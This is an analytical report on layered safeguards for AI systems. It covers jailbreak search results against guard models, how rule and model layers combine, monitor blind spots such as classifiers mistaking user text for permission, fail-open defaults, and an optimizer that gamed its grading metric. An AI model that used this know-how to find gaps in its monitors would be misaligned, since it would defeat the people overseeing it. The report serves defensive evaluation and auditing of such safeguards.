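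The six pairs that include the guard model had correlations (φ) of only 0.014 to 0.110, but these low values don't show that the layers fail nearly independently. The guard model had a breach rate of 3% and the filter for improbable text had one of 72%, so their φ could not have exceeded about 0.11, and it was 0.110. Practically every request that got past the guard model also got past the filter, so the filter added almost no protection beyond the guard model's.

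The baseline needs several runs. On Llama 2, the first two runs had a correlation of 0.504, and no pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm the Vicuna result. After a third run, the average baseline fell to 0.304, and eight pairs exceeded it. The search breached Llama 2 on only about 15 of the 100 requests, so a few changes between runs could change φ substantially. Alotaibi and colleagues judged the comparison inconclusive on this model. Difficulty also explained much less of the association there, only 34%.

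A no-safeguard control is just as useful for measuring input overlap. Every safeguard received the same 800 inputs, taken from all the searches against Vicuna. The filter for improbable text and the early probe stopped none of them, so each had a correlation of exactly 1 with the other and with the unprotected model. Their correlation with each other therefore doesn't show that they tend to miss the same kinds of input.

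On Llama 2, the midway probe stopped 514 of 800 inputs, but nearly all of those would have failed without it. The record of breaches with the probe had a correlation of 0.965 with the record for the unprotected model. An auditor who reported only that the probe stops 64% of attacks would greatly overstate its value.

### Measuring the parts and measuring the whole

Developers often test safeguards one at a time and combine the results. The researchers did the same, counting a breach when every separate search had succeeded on a request, and a false refusal when at least one safeguard caused the model to refuse a harmless prompt. They then tested the assembled systems.

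| Test | Combined from single safeguards | Assembled system |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, six safeguards without the guard model: breaches | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Vicuna, all seven: breaches | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Llama 2, six safeguards without the guard model: breaches | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Vicuna, all seven: false refusals on 100 harmless prompts | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Vicuna, all seven: false refusals on 400 other harmless prompts | 0.90 | 0.995 |

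For the six safeguards on Vicuna, the product rule predicts a breach rate of 0.14. Counting the overlap directly gives 0.47, much closer to the measured 0.57 but still too low. With the guard model included, breaches were too rare for the comparison to be very informative.

The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards. Each pair's measured breach rate was 7 to 9 percentage points above the combined estimate, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone. All six safeguards together had a lower breach rate than the best single safeguard, whose rate was 0.65.

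Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gaps to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the searches could produce gaps of this size for the pairs. Suppose neither safeguard in a pair does anything. A search against the pair would then succeed on 74% of requests, as it does with no safeguard. Two separate searches, however, won't succeed on exactly the same requests. With the baseline correlation of 0.62, both would succeed on

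0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

of the requests. The combined estimate would be 7 points too low even if the safeguards never affected each other. Combining more searches should make the estimate lower still, since each one is another chance for a search to fail by bad luck.

The error can also go the other way. In the first version of the study, the combined estimate for six safeguards was 0.19, but a search against the assembled system found no breach in 100 requests. Between versions, the researchers changed how they set the safeguards' thresholds and fixed a flaw that had let separate searches share random numbers. The result reversed, and the revision doesn't isolate the cause. The reversal shows why a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. When all seven safeguards on Llama 2 had no breaches in 300 attempts, the researchers were careful to say only that they had found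 no successful attack within the search budget.

The gap in false refusals is better evidence of interaction, because no one was searching for harmless prompts that would be refused. Vicuna refused 8% of the harmless prompts with no safeguard, and between 8% and 39% with a single safeguard. If the safeguards' refusals were independent, the combined rate would be 81%. But the refusals overlap heavily, and only 60 of the 100 prompts were refused with at least one of the single safeguards, which lowers the estimate to 60%. The assembled system refused all 60 of those prompts and another 23 that Vicuna had not refused with any single safeguard.

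This happened because some of the safeguards change what the others receive. The added instruction and the altered copies affect what Vicuna generates, so the probes read different internal activity than they did when tested alone. An auditor can calculate the errors of any arrangement from separately recorded verdicts only if each layer would receive the same input in the assembled system.

The same comparison was uninformative on Llama 2. The unprotected model already refused half of the harmless prompts, and the system with all seven safeguards refused every one.

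### The same guard model under two adversaries

The guard model looked by far the best safeguard when the first search program breached it only 3% of the time. The researchers then tried a second program, which tested a median of only 24 wordings per request, compared with 720 for the first, but breached the guard model 19% of the time.

The second program had a smaller budget and, as expected, was much less successful against every other safeguard. It still did better against the guard model, so the original 3% must partly reflect how the first program worded its requests. Of the 300 attempts on the guard model, the first program alone succeeded on six, the second alone on 55, and both on three. Someone who used both programs would have succeeded on 64, or 21%.

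| Safeguard on Vicuna | Breach rate, first program | Breach rate, second program |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Instruction encouraging refusal | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Majority vote over altered copies | 0.65 | 0.19 |

A developer who could use only one safeguard would choose the guard model based on the first test, but the added instruction based on the second. Alotaibi and colleagues defend the guard model by saying that 81% of the second program's attempts still failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard. These figures come from separate searches, so the difference between them doesn't exactly measure what the guard model contributes.

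No pair stood out from the baseline with the second program either, so that result doesn't depend on one search method, although the ranking of individual safeguards does. Two runs with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model was above that, by 0.030.

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo, 2026) gives a more favorable account of layering. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. Across 19 attacks and 15 defenses, no single defense was always best, but well-chosen combinations provided substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. These results are useful for choosing defenses against similar attacks, but they don't show how a combination would hold up against someone who designs a new attack for it. Researchers have already defeated pipelines of safeguards stage by stage.

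The figures from Vicuna and Llama 2 shouldn't be applied to current systems. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the experiments covered only single requests, not long conversations or agents that act through tools. The results differed even between these two models. The researchers took the inputs found by the search against the majority vote and ran them with and without that safeguard. On Vicuna, the safeguard lowered the breach rate from 74% to 60%. On Llama 2, the rate was 53% with the safeguard and 42% without it, although that difference could be due to chance.

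Even with larger models, correlations between safeguards can be measured only if the adversary sometimes succeeds, so the method works best on weak safeguards and is least informative about strong ones. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest two quick checks before a full study. Testers would run the search and the harmless prompts on the unprotected model, and continue only if some attacks succeed and some harmless prompts get answers.

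## How a rule layer and a model layer affect each other in one pipeline

Most of the calculations so far treat each layer's errors as fixed and measure how they overlap. In a working pipeline, the layers also change each other's errors, because one layer may determine which cases another receives, override its output, or pass it a result that influences that output.

### What the later layer receives

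*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes the software that supplied the rule layer in the correlation experiments. The software gives each action that an AI agent proposes one of four verdicts. "Allow" and "warn" let the action go ahead, "block" stops it, and "review" holds it for a person. In one test, Yang added DeepSeek-V3 as a model judge after the rules. A block from the rules was final. Every other action went to the judge, and the more severe of the two verdicts stood.

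The test used 630 actions, of which 344 were dangerous enough to deserve a block, 98 deserved a warning and 188 deserved neither. On its own, the judge missed six of the dangerous actions, or 1.7%. When the rules ran first, they caught all but 22 of the dangerous actions, so dangerous actions made up only about 7% of what reached the judge, compared with 55% of the full set. The judge failed to stop one of the 22, or 4.5%. One miss is too few to show that these actions were harder for the judge, but the 1.7% was measured on all 344 dangerous actions, not on these 22 alone. At the hospital, the model layer's overall false alarm rate was also a poor guide to its performance behind the rules. It raised false alarms on 2% of all safe orders, but on 58% of the safe orders that the rule layer flagged.

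If the more severe verdict always wins and neither layer sees the other's verdict, swapping the layers changes the cost of running the system but not its errors. It also changes what each layer logs, because the later layer has no record of cases it never received.

Sometimes a model prepares the input for the rules. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways of combining language models with rules. In one of them, the model reads a document and turns it into facts, and the rules draw conclusions from those facts. A rule with the correct dose limit can then give the wrong verdict if the model misread the dose. Before a rule accepts a fact, the software can check that the passage the model quotes occurs in the document. This catches invented passages, but not a relevant sentence that the model overlooked. The rule layer in Yang's correlation experiments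 read no model output, so its near-zero correlation with the judges isn't evidence about rules that depend on a model for their facts.

### Who may overrule whom

When the layers disagree, designers have to decide which layer's result to use. The table compares three common arrangements. "Unsure" covers any case that the rules neither clearly stop nor clearly pass.

| Rules | Model | Most severe verdict wins | Model may release | Model consulted only when rules are unsure |
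|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop (model not asked) |
| Stop | Pass | Stop | Pass | Stop (model not asked) |
| Unsure | Stop | Stop | Stop | Stop |
| Unsure | Pass | Review | Pass | Pass |
| Pass | Stop | Stop | Pass (model not asked) | Pass (model not asked) |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (model not asked) | Pass (model not asked) |

If the pipeline uses the most severe verdict, adding a layer cannot cause a new miss. Handschuh and colleagues give an example from a hackathon, an agent that pays invoices. In a blind test with 600 invoices that it should not have paid, the agent paid 337 with only a small language model, 174 with only the code checks, and 29 when the stricter of the two verdicts decided. The product rule would have predicted 98. After the developers added more checks, the agent paid none of the 300 bad invoices in a test. The combined system also held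 7 of 200 legitimate invoices, compared with 2 for the model alone, because each layer adds its own false alarms. The invoices were synthetic, and Handschuh and colleagues took the figures from the developers' files without rerunning the tests.

Letting the model release cases that an earlier layer flagged reduces false alarms but increases misses. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage check on a coding agent's actions. The first stage answers yes or no and errs toward blocking. The second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged and can release them. On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. Both stages use the same model, so this doesn't test a model overruling rules, but the mechanism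 is the same. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but then mistaken something the user had said for permission.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, argues that a model should never be able to override a rule. Wahi ran systems that automatically rewrite prompts and use a language model to grade each proposed change. A change takes effect only if it passes both the mechanical checks and the grader, so the grader can't approve a change that the checks rejected. Certified fallback controllers in safety-critical systems rely on a similar order of authority.

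Preventing the model from dismissing a rule's alert works well for rules that are nearly always right when they fire, but poorly for drug alerts, since doctors override most of them. A hospital could let the model dismiss a routine interaction warning but not a warning about a tenfold overdose.

### What the judge added to AgentTrust's rules

Yang's 630-action test shows the effect of taking the most severe verdict as final. Accuracy here is the share of actions given exactly the right verdict.

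| | Rules alone | Judge alone | Rules and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses | 6.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Accuracy | 95.4% | 85.1% | 90.5% |

The judge nearly eliminated the misses, yet accuracy fell by about five percentage points. This set contains far more dangerous actions than safe ones, and the judge prevented 21 misses while adding only five false alarms. These counts contradict Yang's explanation for the fall, which is that safe actions outnumber dangerous ones and the new false alarms therefore outweigh the misses avoided.

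The number of exactly right verdicts fell by 31. The five false alarms account for only five of those, so at least 26 must come from the 98 actions that deserved a warning. These actions went from a correct warning, which lets an action proceed, to a block or a review, which doesn't. The false alarm rate doesn't include them because Yang calculated it only over the 188 safe actions. The system therefore stopped 21 more dangerous actions, but it also held up at least 26 that should have gone ahead with a warning.

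Yang found that the judge tended to escalate routine but unusual commands, and suggested telling it more about the project, such as whether a command affects a live system. On a separate set of 300 actions, the judge cut misses from 5.4% to 0.8% but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0%. Neither result is a reliable forecast, because the judge was a model from December 2024 and the team had patched the rules using cases from the 630. The rules would probably miss more on unfamiliar actions.

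Yang still recommends combining the rule and model layers for agents that can do irreversible damage, but prefers the rules alone for everyday programming tools, where each refusal annoys a user.

### What never reaches the model

Yang also tried consulting the judge only when the rules returned "warn" or "review". On the 300 actions, the full combination had prevented six misses and added nine false alarms. In a pilot on the same set, the restricted version kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added about 30% as many false alarms, or roughly five misses prevented and three false alarms added. That is a good tradeoff, but it rests on very few cases.

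The restricted arrangement can't catch a dangerous action that the rules allow outright. Suppose the hospital's rule layer fails to stop 100 dangerous orders. It is unsure about 60 of them and allows the other 40. Even a perfect model would miss those 40, because they never reach it. A perfect model that saw every order and could stop any of them would miss none.

The number of cases that take the fast path depends on what the rules do when nothing matches. AgentTrust returns "allow" for an action that matches no rule and no risk pattern, unless an administrator changes the default to "review". By default, "allow" therefore covers both actions known to be safe and actions that nobody wrote a rule for. Handschuh and colleagues use rules that can also return "unknown", and send only those cases onward. They have not yet measured how well this works. Under such rules, an order for a new drug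 with no entry in the interaction table would go to the model.

Fast paths can handle most decisions. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), another system for screening agents' actions, sends only 3.1% of decisions to its model judge in one configuration, so its overall error rate depends mainly on the layers before the judge. In Anthropic's auto mode, the classifier is skipped for file reads and edits inside the user's project and for anything that matches the user's own "always allow" rules. When auto mode starts, Anthropic removes the broadest of those rules, such as blanket permission to run shell commands, because they would let the most dangerous actions skip the classifier. It concedes that its list of rules to remove is bound to be incomplete. These fast paths now affect many users, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces the change for the Pro, Max, Ultra and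 Team plans.

A cache is a less obvious fast path. AgentTrust stores the judge's verdicts and reuses them for identical requests until they expire. This saves money, but if the judge wrongly allows an action, the cache repeats the mistake. A new call might catch it, since a model's verdicts can vary between runs.

### Timeouts and unreadable answers

A model layer can also fail to give a verdict because the service is down, the answer arrives too late, or the software can't read the answer. How the pipeline handles these failures is a design decision that can undo the rest of the design. Handschuh and colleagues found one system that recorded an unreachable judge as a "yes" and another that recorded an unreadable reply as "clean".

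Some failures produce no error message. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), which describes a system for finding rare diseases, reports that the system's model returned an empty answer whenever one setting was missing, because the model's text had gone into a different field. In a safety check, software that reads an empty answer as "no problem found" would pass every case while appearing to work.

A default value can improve the measured results. In one of Wahi's systems, a language model rated code from 1 to 5 while a second model rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to reference scores. The second model replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The first model then returned text without ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for every item without warning. Since 3 was close to the average reference score, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken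 instructions.

Handschuh and colleagues distinguish two safer policies. A strict union treats a failed call as the cautious verdict, so the system holds the case. A rule floor leaves the rules' verdict in place. Suppose the hospital's model layer is down 1% of the time, at random, and about 10,000 orders arrive during the outages, 10 of them dangerous. A rule floor stops nine of the dangerous orders and about 100 safe ones. A strict union stops all 10 dangerous orders, but pharmacists have to clear about 9,900 more orders to catch the one that the rules miss.

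The calculation changes if failures concentrate on dangerous cases. This may happen when a platform filter blocks a judge's answers, as one did on 40 of Yang's cases. The right policy also depends on how harmful a miss would be. *PolicyGuard* (2026) screens coding agents' outgoing content for confidential data and blocks it after a timeout, a network error, an unreadable reply or an unrecognized verdict. The stated reason is that a leak is irreversible, while a false alarm only inconveniences a programmer.

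A pipeline needs a default for missing information, just as it does for a missing verdict. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a check on mental-health chatbots that assumes the worst when it can't establish a fact. The check wrongly flagged 48.1% of the items that broke no rule, compared with 28.4% for a model judge. In one test, it added a referral to professional help to 364 chatbot replies, 359 of them because it couldn't determine how distressed or impaired the user was.

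If the judge is unreachable or its answer is unreadable, AgentTrust takes a middle course and returns "review" with a confidence of 0.3, lower than any score it gives in normal operation. So when the system consults the judge about warnings, actions that would have gone ahead with a warning wait for a person during an outage.

Yang reports 13 automated tests of AgentTrust's safety guarantees, but only three concern the judge. Two remove the access key for one of the two supported providers, and one checks that the system explains why it fell back to "review". The fallback guarantee also covers timeouts, server errors and unreadable answers, but none of the listed tests simulates those. An auditor could simulate them by cutting the connection, delaying the reply and sending back a malformed answer. The auditor should also find out what happens to a "review" verdict when no one is available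 to handle it. Anthropic's auto mode hands the session to the user after three denials in a row or 20 in total, and ends the process if there is no user to ask.

### Whether one layer should see the other's verdict

Designers often give a later layer the earlier layer's verdict as context. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured how this can affect the later layer's judgment.

The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps, each handled by a language model agent. In the defective runs, the researcher introduced a fault at one of the first five steps, such as a missing record or a quantity that contradicted earlier documents. Each agent filed a report that flagged any problem, gave its type, and identified the step that was the suspected source. The report ended with free text. A different language model, the auditor, read the six reports and the initial documentation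 and named the step where the fault began.

Arslan then deleted one clause from each report, the one giving the suspected origin, and reran the auditor on the same cases. The table separates cases where at least one agent had suggested the true origin from cases where none had.

| Agents | Their suggestions | Auditor correct with suggestions | Without | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
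| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 (35.3 to 46.9) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 (−25.5 to −4.9) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 (22.6 to 30.6) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 (−12.6 to −5.6) |

When the suggestions were wrong, the auditor's accuracy was far below the 20% expected from guessing among the five steps. It was capable of better, since it was right 60% to 69% of the time when it read the raw documents for the same cases. Removing the clause closed much, but not all, of that gap.

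Wrong suggestions also harmed two more capable auditors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Removing those suggestions gained 8.5 to 39.0 points with these auditors, and 47.7 and 61.1 points in a second simulation, about software delivery. The loss from removing correct suggestions was less consistent, ranging from 1.5 to 30.0 points with the more capable auditors, with no clear loss in the software simulation.

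A related test used fault-free runs and a neutral prompt, which said there might or might not be a fault. When all the agents stayed silent, the auditor accused no one in 7,996 cases. When an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor blamed an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with the GPT agents and 62.6% with the Claude agents. The auditor mostly repeated the agents' reports, so it added little as a second check.

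These results support a simple design rule: a layer that is meant to be independent should receive the case but not the other layer's verdict. But withholding a verdict also withholds useful information whenever the verdict is right. Arslan expresses the net effect as

net change = P(wrong) × change when wrong + P(right) × change when right

Given the figures in the table, hiding the suggestions improves accuracy if more than about a quarter of them are wrong. A hospital might conclude that its model layer should see the rule layer's verdicts, because they are right on 90% of dangerous orders and 99% of safe ones.

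That conclusion would be a mistake for misses under veto wiring. The system already stops the 900 dangerous orders that the rule layer catches, whatever the model does. The model can only help with the other 100, and on those the rule layer's "pass" is always wrong. If the model tends to follow that verdict, it will miss the only dangerous orders it could help stop. Hiding the verdict would probably give doctors more false alarms, though, because a model that follows a "pass" also flags fewer safe orders. This applies Arslan's finding by analogy, because the experiment was about locating faults and didn't involve a rule layer.

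When the model's job is to release alerts, its input must include what the rule found. The hospital can state that the order exceeds the maximum daily dose without adding that the order is dangerous. Arslan similarly suggests putting observations and conclusions in separate fields so that the system can hide the conclusions from an auditor. The prompt itself can also contain a conclusion. An earlier version of Arslan's prompt stated that a fault had been introduced. On runs with no fault and no alarms, the auditor accepted this false claim 62.3% of the time with the GPT agents and 83.3% with the Claude agents. A prompt that begins "the following order was flagged as dangerous" could have the same effect.

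Several systems share information between layers. The "hybrid judge" in *VEPA* (2026) receives the formal rules in its prompt and decides whether to apply, skip or override each one. That may improve its verdicts, but the judge's errors will no longer be independent of gaps in the rules. In long sessions, AgentTrust can send its judge only the newest text and a summary of the judge's previous verdict, with an instruction not to analyse the earlier material again. In a simulation, these shorter requests cut the estimated text sent to the model by 87%. The simulation never called a model, so it couldn't show whether the judge's early mistakes affect later verdicts.

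Anthropic's auto mode classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. This keeps the agent from arguing for its own actions and keeps hostile text in web pages from reaching the classifier. When Anthropic included the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's instructions. Without them, though, it sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up the name of a job or made it up. Removing the user's messages as well lowered the miss rate further, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

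### How maintenance makes layers more alike

Even layers that start out independent can grow alike as people maintain them. A natural way to improve the hospital's system is to learn from the orders on which the two layers disagree. At φ = 0.4, each layer misses 100 dangerous orders, and both miss 46 of them. Staff write rules to cover the 54 orders that only the model stopped. Later, they use the improved rules to label training data for the model, which learns to stop the 54 orders that only the rules had caught.

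| | Rule layer misses | Model layer misses | Both miss | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 46 | 0.40 |
| After staff write rules from the model's catches | 46 | 100 | 46 | 0.66 |
| After they tune the model on the rules' labels | 46 | 46 | 46 | 1.00 |

Each layer now looks more than twice as good, but the system still misses the same 46 orders. Neither layer had flagged them, so they never showed up as disagreements. Both layers now miss the same orders, so the hospital could switch either one off without missing any more.

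Changing the order of the steps could make the system worse, because a model tuned on the original rules' labels learns that the orders the rule layer missed are safe. If it learned this perfectly, it would miss the same 100 orders as the rule layer, raising joint misses from 46 to 100. Something similar happened in one of Wahi's systems, where a wrong label led the optimizer to delete correct compliance rules so that its output would match the label.

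Some designs routinely use a model's judgments to write or revise rules. Handschuh and colleagues propose turning verdicts that a model gives repeatedly into candidate rules, which saves model calls but can also copy the model's mistakes into the rules. *HASTE* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) automatically rewrites an agent's safety controls using feedback from a model judge. If the judge wrongly considers an attack harmless, its feedback gives no reason to add a control against it. The method still lowered the average attack success rate on one benchmark from 51% to 36% across four models, even without example attacks to learn from.

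To reduce joint misses, staff need dangerous cases that neither layer found, for example from incident reports or pharmacists who check a random sample of passed orders. They also need to keep some of these cases out of the updates. In each round, Xiong and colleagues withhold newly generated attacks from the components that plan and write the new controls, so that those components can't fit the controls to the test.

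Rules that staff write to cover a model's known misses can make the two layers look unusually complementary, because the rules fit that version of the model. When the provider replaces it, the new version will have different misses, and the old rules may not cover them.

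## How far safety-critical software may rely on a model layer

Engineers who design reactors, aircraft and chemical plants often add a second protection in case the first fails. They then have to decide how much risk reduction to claim for it, which they call taking credit. If the hospital's managers take credit for the model layer, they can accept a weaker rule layer or fewer pharmacists' checks. Otherwise, the rules and the pharmacists have to make the system safe enough without the model, and anything it catches reduces the risk further.

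### The beta factor

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems. It grades a safety function by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed. A classifier's miss rate is the same kind of number. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) lists the four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 requires a probability below 0.1, and each higher level lowers the limit by a factor of ten.

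The example in *SIL Calculations* is a system that closes valves when the pressure in a plant gets too high. Each valve develops hidden dangerous failures at a rate of 2.1 per million hours, and staff test it once a year. A failure stays hidden for half a year on average, so a single valve's probability of failure is about 0.0092.

A second valve helps less than the product rule suggests, because one cause, such as a bad maintenance procedure, can disable both. The beta factor, β, is the share of a valve's failures that come from such common causes. If either valve is enough to stop the flow, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give the approximate probability that both have failed as

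((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

where λ is the failure rate and τ is the time between tests. The squared term covers separate failures, and the other term covers shared ones. (Multiplying the two valves' average probabilities would put a 4 under the squared term. The 3 is there because both valves are more likely to have failed late in the year, so the time since the last test acts as a shared difficulty.)

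With a β of 10%, separate failures contribute 0.00009 and shared failures 0.00092, so shared failures make up about nine tenths of the total of about 0.0010. The 61508 Association gets 0.00105 from a fuller formula that also counts repair time. The second valve makes failure 9 times less likely, which puts the pair alone in the SIL 2 range. If β were zero, it would make failure 81 times less likely and put the pair in the SIL 3 range.

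The formula for joint misses has a similar form. If both layers have the same miss rate p, it can be rearranged as

joint miss rate = φp + (1 − φ)p²

so φ plays roughly the role of β. In the hospital, p is 0.1 and φ is 0.4, and the first term accounts for 40 of the 46 joint misses.

Engineers usually estimate β rather than measure it. IEC 61508 includes a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. The score gives a β of 0.5% to 5% for the logic and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that some questions are ambiguous, that the scores seem arbitrary, and that fixing one or two weaknesses doesn't change the result. These ranges would also be far too low for pairs of language models. Yang's pairs of judges had a φ between 0.33 and 0.60 when review verdicts counted as misses. If the hospital assumed a β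 of 10%, it would expect 19 joint misses instead of 46.

A more basic reason not to borrow these figures is that the calculation covers random hardware failures, which happen when parts wear out or break. Analog Devices, a chip maker, explains that IEC 61508 separately requires a safety function to be free of design errors. A language model misses an order because of its training, its prompt or the text it is given. That is much closer to a design error than to a worn-out part, so even a very small β wouldn't show whether the model is fit for the job.

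In the valve example, risk reduction also depends on how many hidden failures the tests reveal. When the 61508 Association assumed that the yearly tests reveal only 85% of the valves' hidden failures and 90% of the pressure sensors', the system's risk reduction factor fell from 717 to 295. A hospital has the same problem if its pharmacists can't recognize some kinds of dangerous order, because checking more often won't reveal those misses.

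### Independence as a condition for credit

ISO 26262, a standard for carmakers, deals with design errors more directly. It gives each safety requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. Under certain conditions, a carmaker can split one requirement between two redundant elements and develop each to a lower level. *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) says the method is for systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and doesn't lower the targets for random hardware failures. It adds that companies have applied the method in ways that don't all fit the standard's intent.

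The main condition for splitting a safety requirement between two elements is that they are sufficiently independent. If they aren't, *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains, both keep the original level and the split gains nothing. The part of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) that covers these splits therefore also sets requirements for analysing dependent failures. ISO has listed that part for revision since July 2024.

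The analysis has to consider cascading failures as well as common causes. According to exida, a safety consultancy, the standard calls it "interference" when a failure spreads from an element with a lower level, or none, to one with a higher level and breaks a safety requirement. This would happen in a hospital if a language model misread a dose in free text and passed the wrong dose to the rule layer.

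The process industry applies similar conditions to each safeguard. In layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often an accident would happen without safeguards and reduce the estimate for each independent protection layer. Engineers Ireland lists four properties that such a layer needs, and the table shows how they apply to the hospital.

| Property | Rule on maximum daily dose | Model layer |
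|---|---|---|
| Specific to a hazard | Yes, for overdoses of listed drugs | Only if the hospital measures its misses for each hazard separately |
| Independent of other safeguards | Yes, if no model supplies the dose | No, if it sees the rule layer's verdict or relies on the same faulty input |
| Dependable | Staff can test it on both sides of every limit | It misses 10% of dangerous orders, just short of SIL 1 |
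| Auditable | Staff can read the rule and its change history | Only if the hospital logs the served version and can test it again |

The consultancy Primatech notes that a safeguard can qualify as a protection layer for one hazard and not for another. The dose rule can't be credited with protecting against an allergy that appears only in the patient's notes. The model layer might catch the allergy, but its overall miss rate doesn't show how well it detects allergies. HSL (2016), from the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes the rules for protection layers as a guard against dependent failures. This is why engineers check that layers are independent before multiplying their failure probabilities.

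### A channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a case in which engineers can multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. Its main protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults. It was required to fail on at most one demand in 1,000. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down, and engineers might reasonably believe that its design has no faults.

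Channel A is the complex one and channel B is the simple one. Either can bring the system to safety, an arrangement called veto wiring. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let p_B be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
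2. Perfection is a property of B as a whole and doesn't change from one demand to the next. If the two probabilities are known, learning that B is imperfect says nothing about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
3. The two events are therefore independent, and the probability of system failure is at most p_A × p_B.

The second step doesn't work with two failure rates. If B fails on a demand, that demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail on it too. An engineer with two failure rates would also need the covariance from Littlewood and Miller's model, and that covariance is very hard to estimate. Littlewood and Rushby avoid estimating it by pessimistically assuming that an imperfect B fails every time A does. This assumption makes the bound safe but often much too high.

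Suppose the hospital's model layer misses 10% of overdoses, and there is a 1% chance that the dose rule has a flaw. The bound on the share of overdoses that get through is then 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. This is an average over hospitals that wrote and checked the rule equally carefully, not the rate any one hospital will see. Out of 100 such hospitals, 99 would have a perfect rule and let no overdoses through. The other would let through up to a tenth of them, and no hospital would know whether it was that one.

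The argument is also more reliable than a correlation when an adversary searches for inputs that get through. The adversary may find orders that the model layer always misses, which raises p_A to 1 and the bound to p_B, or 1%. But in the 99 hospitals with a perfect rule, the adversary still can't find an order that gets through.

### What doubt does to the product

In practice nobody knows p_A or p_B exactly, and the uncertainties about them can be correlated. Suppose the managers think there is a 50% chance that their staff understood the dosing policy. If the staff understood it, p_A is 0.05 and p_B is 0.002. If they didn't, p_A is 0.15 and p_B is 0.018. The averages are still 0.1 and 0.01, and their product is 0.001. But the average of the two products, 0.0001 and 0.0027, is 0.0014, which is 40% higher. The extra 0.0004 is again a covariance, but it comes from the managers' uncertainty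 about p_A and p_B rather than from how the layers fail.

To deal with this, Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C that something common to both channels is wrong, such as a misunderstood requirement. They assume that the system is then certain to fail. If C absorbs all the dependence between the two doubts, the probability of system failure is at most

C + P_A × P_B

where P_A and P_B are now the assessors' average estimates. In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, P_A is 10⁻³ and P_B is 10⁻², which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that comes from C. If P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, their product would be only 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be just above 10⁻⁵. Better channels can't lower it any further. British nuclear assessors likewise have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for claims about common-cause faults, which Littlewood and Rushby take as a sign that some doubt about the top-level requirements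 always remains.

For the hospital, C would include the chance that the drug reference behind the rule is wrong and the model learned the same wrong dose. If the managers estimate this chance at one in 1,000, the bound rises from 0.001 to 0.002.

Littlewood and Povyakalo developed another method, which is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, they can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. This needs no assumption about how the two doubts are related. But it doesn't limit how high the failure probability could be in the other 15% of cases, so it can't replace an estimate of the average risk.

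The two numbers also need different evidence. For p_A, testers can run the channel on randomly chosen demands that match real use, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 10⁻⁴. For p_B, Littlewood and Rushby rely on simplicity, mathematical proof and testing without failure, and they consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*.

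### When a rule layer qualifies

A single failure in the final tests disproves the claim that B is perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel. Most rule layers fail this standard. Yang's rule layer missed 75 of 560 dangerous actions, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1, and the bound is the miss rate of the model layer. The rules did catch many actions that the judges missed, but an auditor can no longer use the theorem to show this and has to count joint misses instead.

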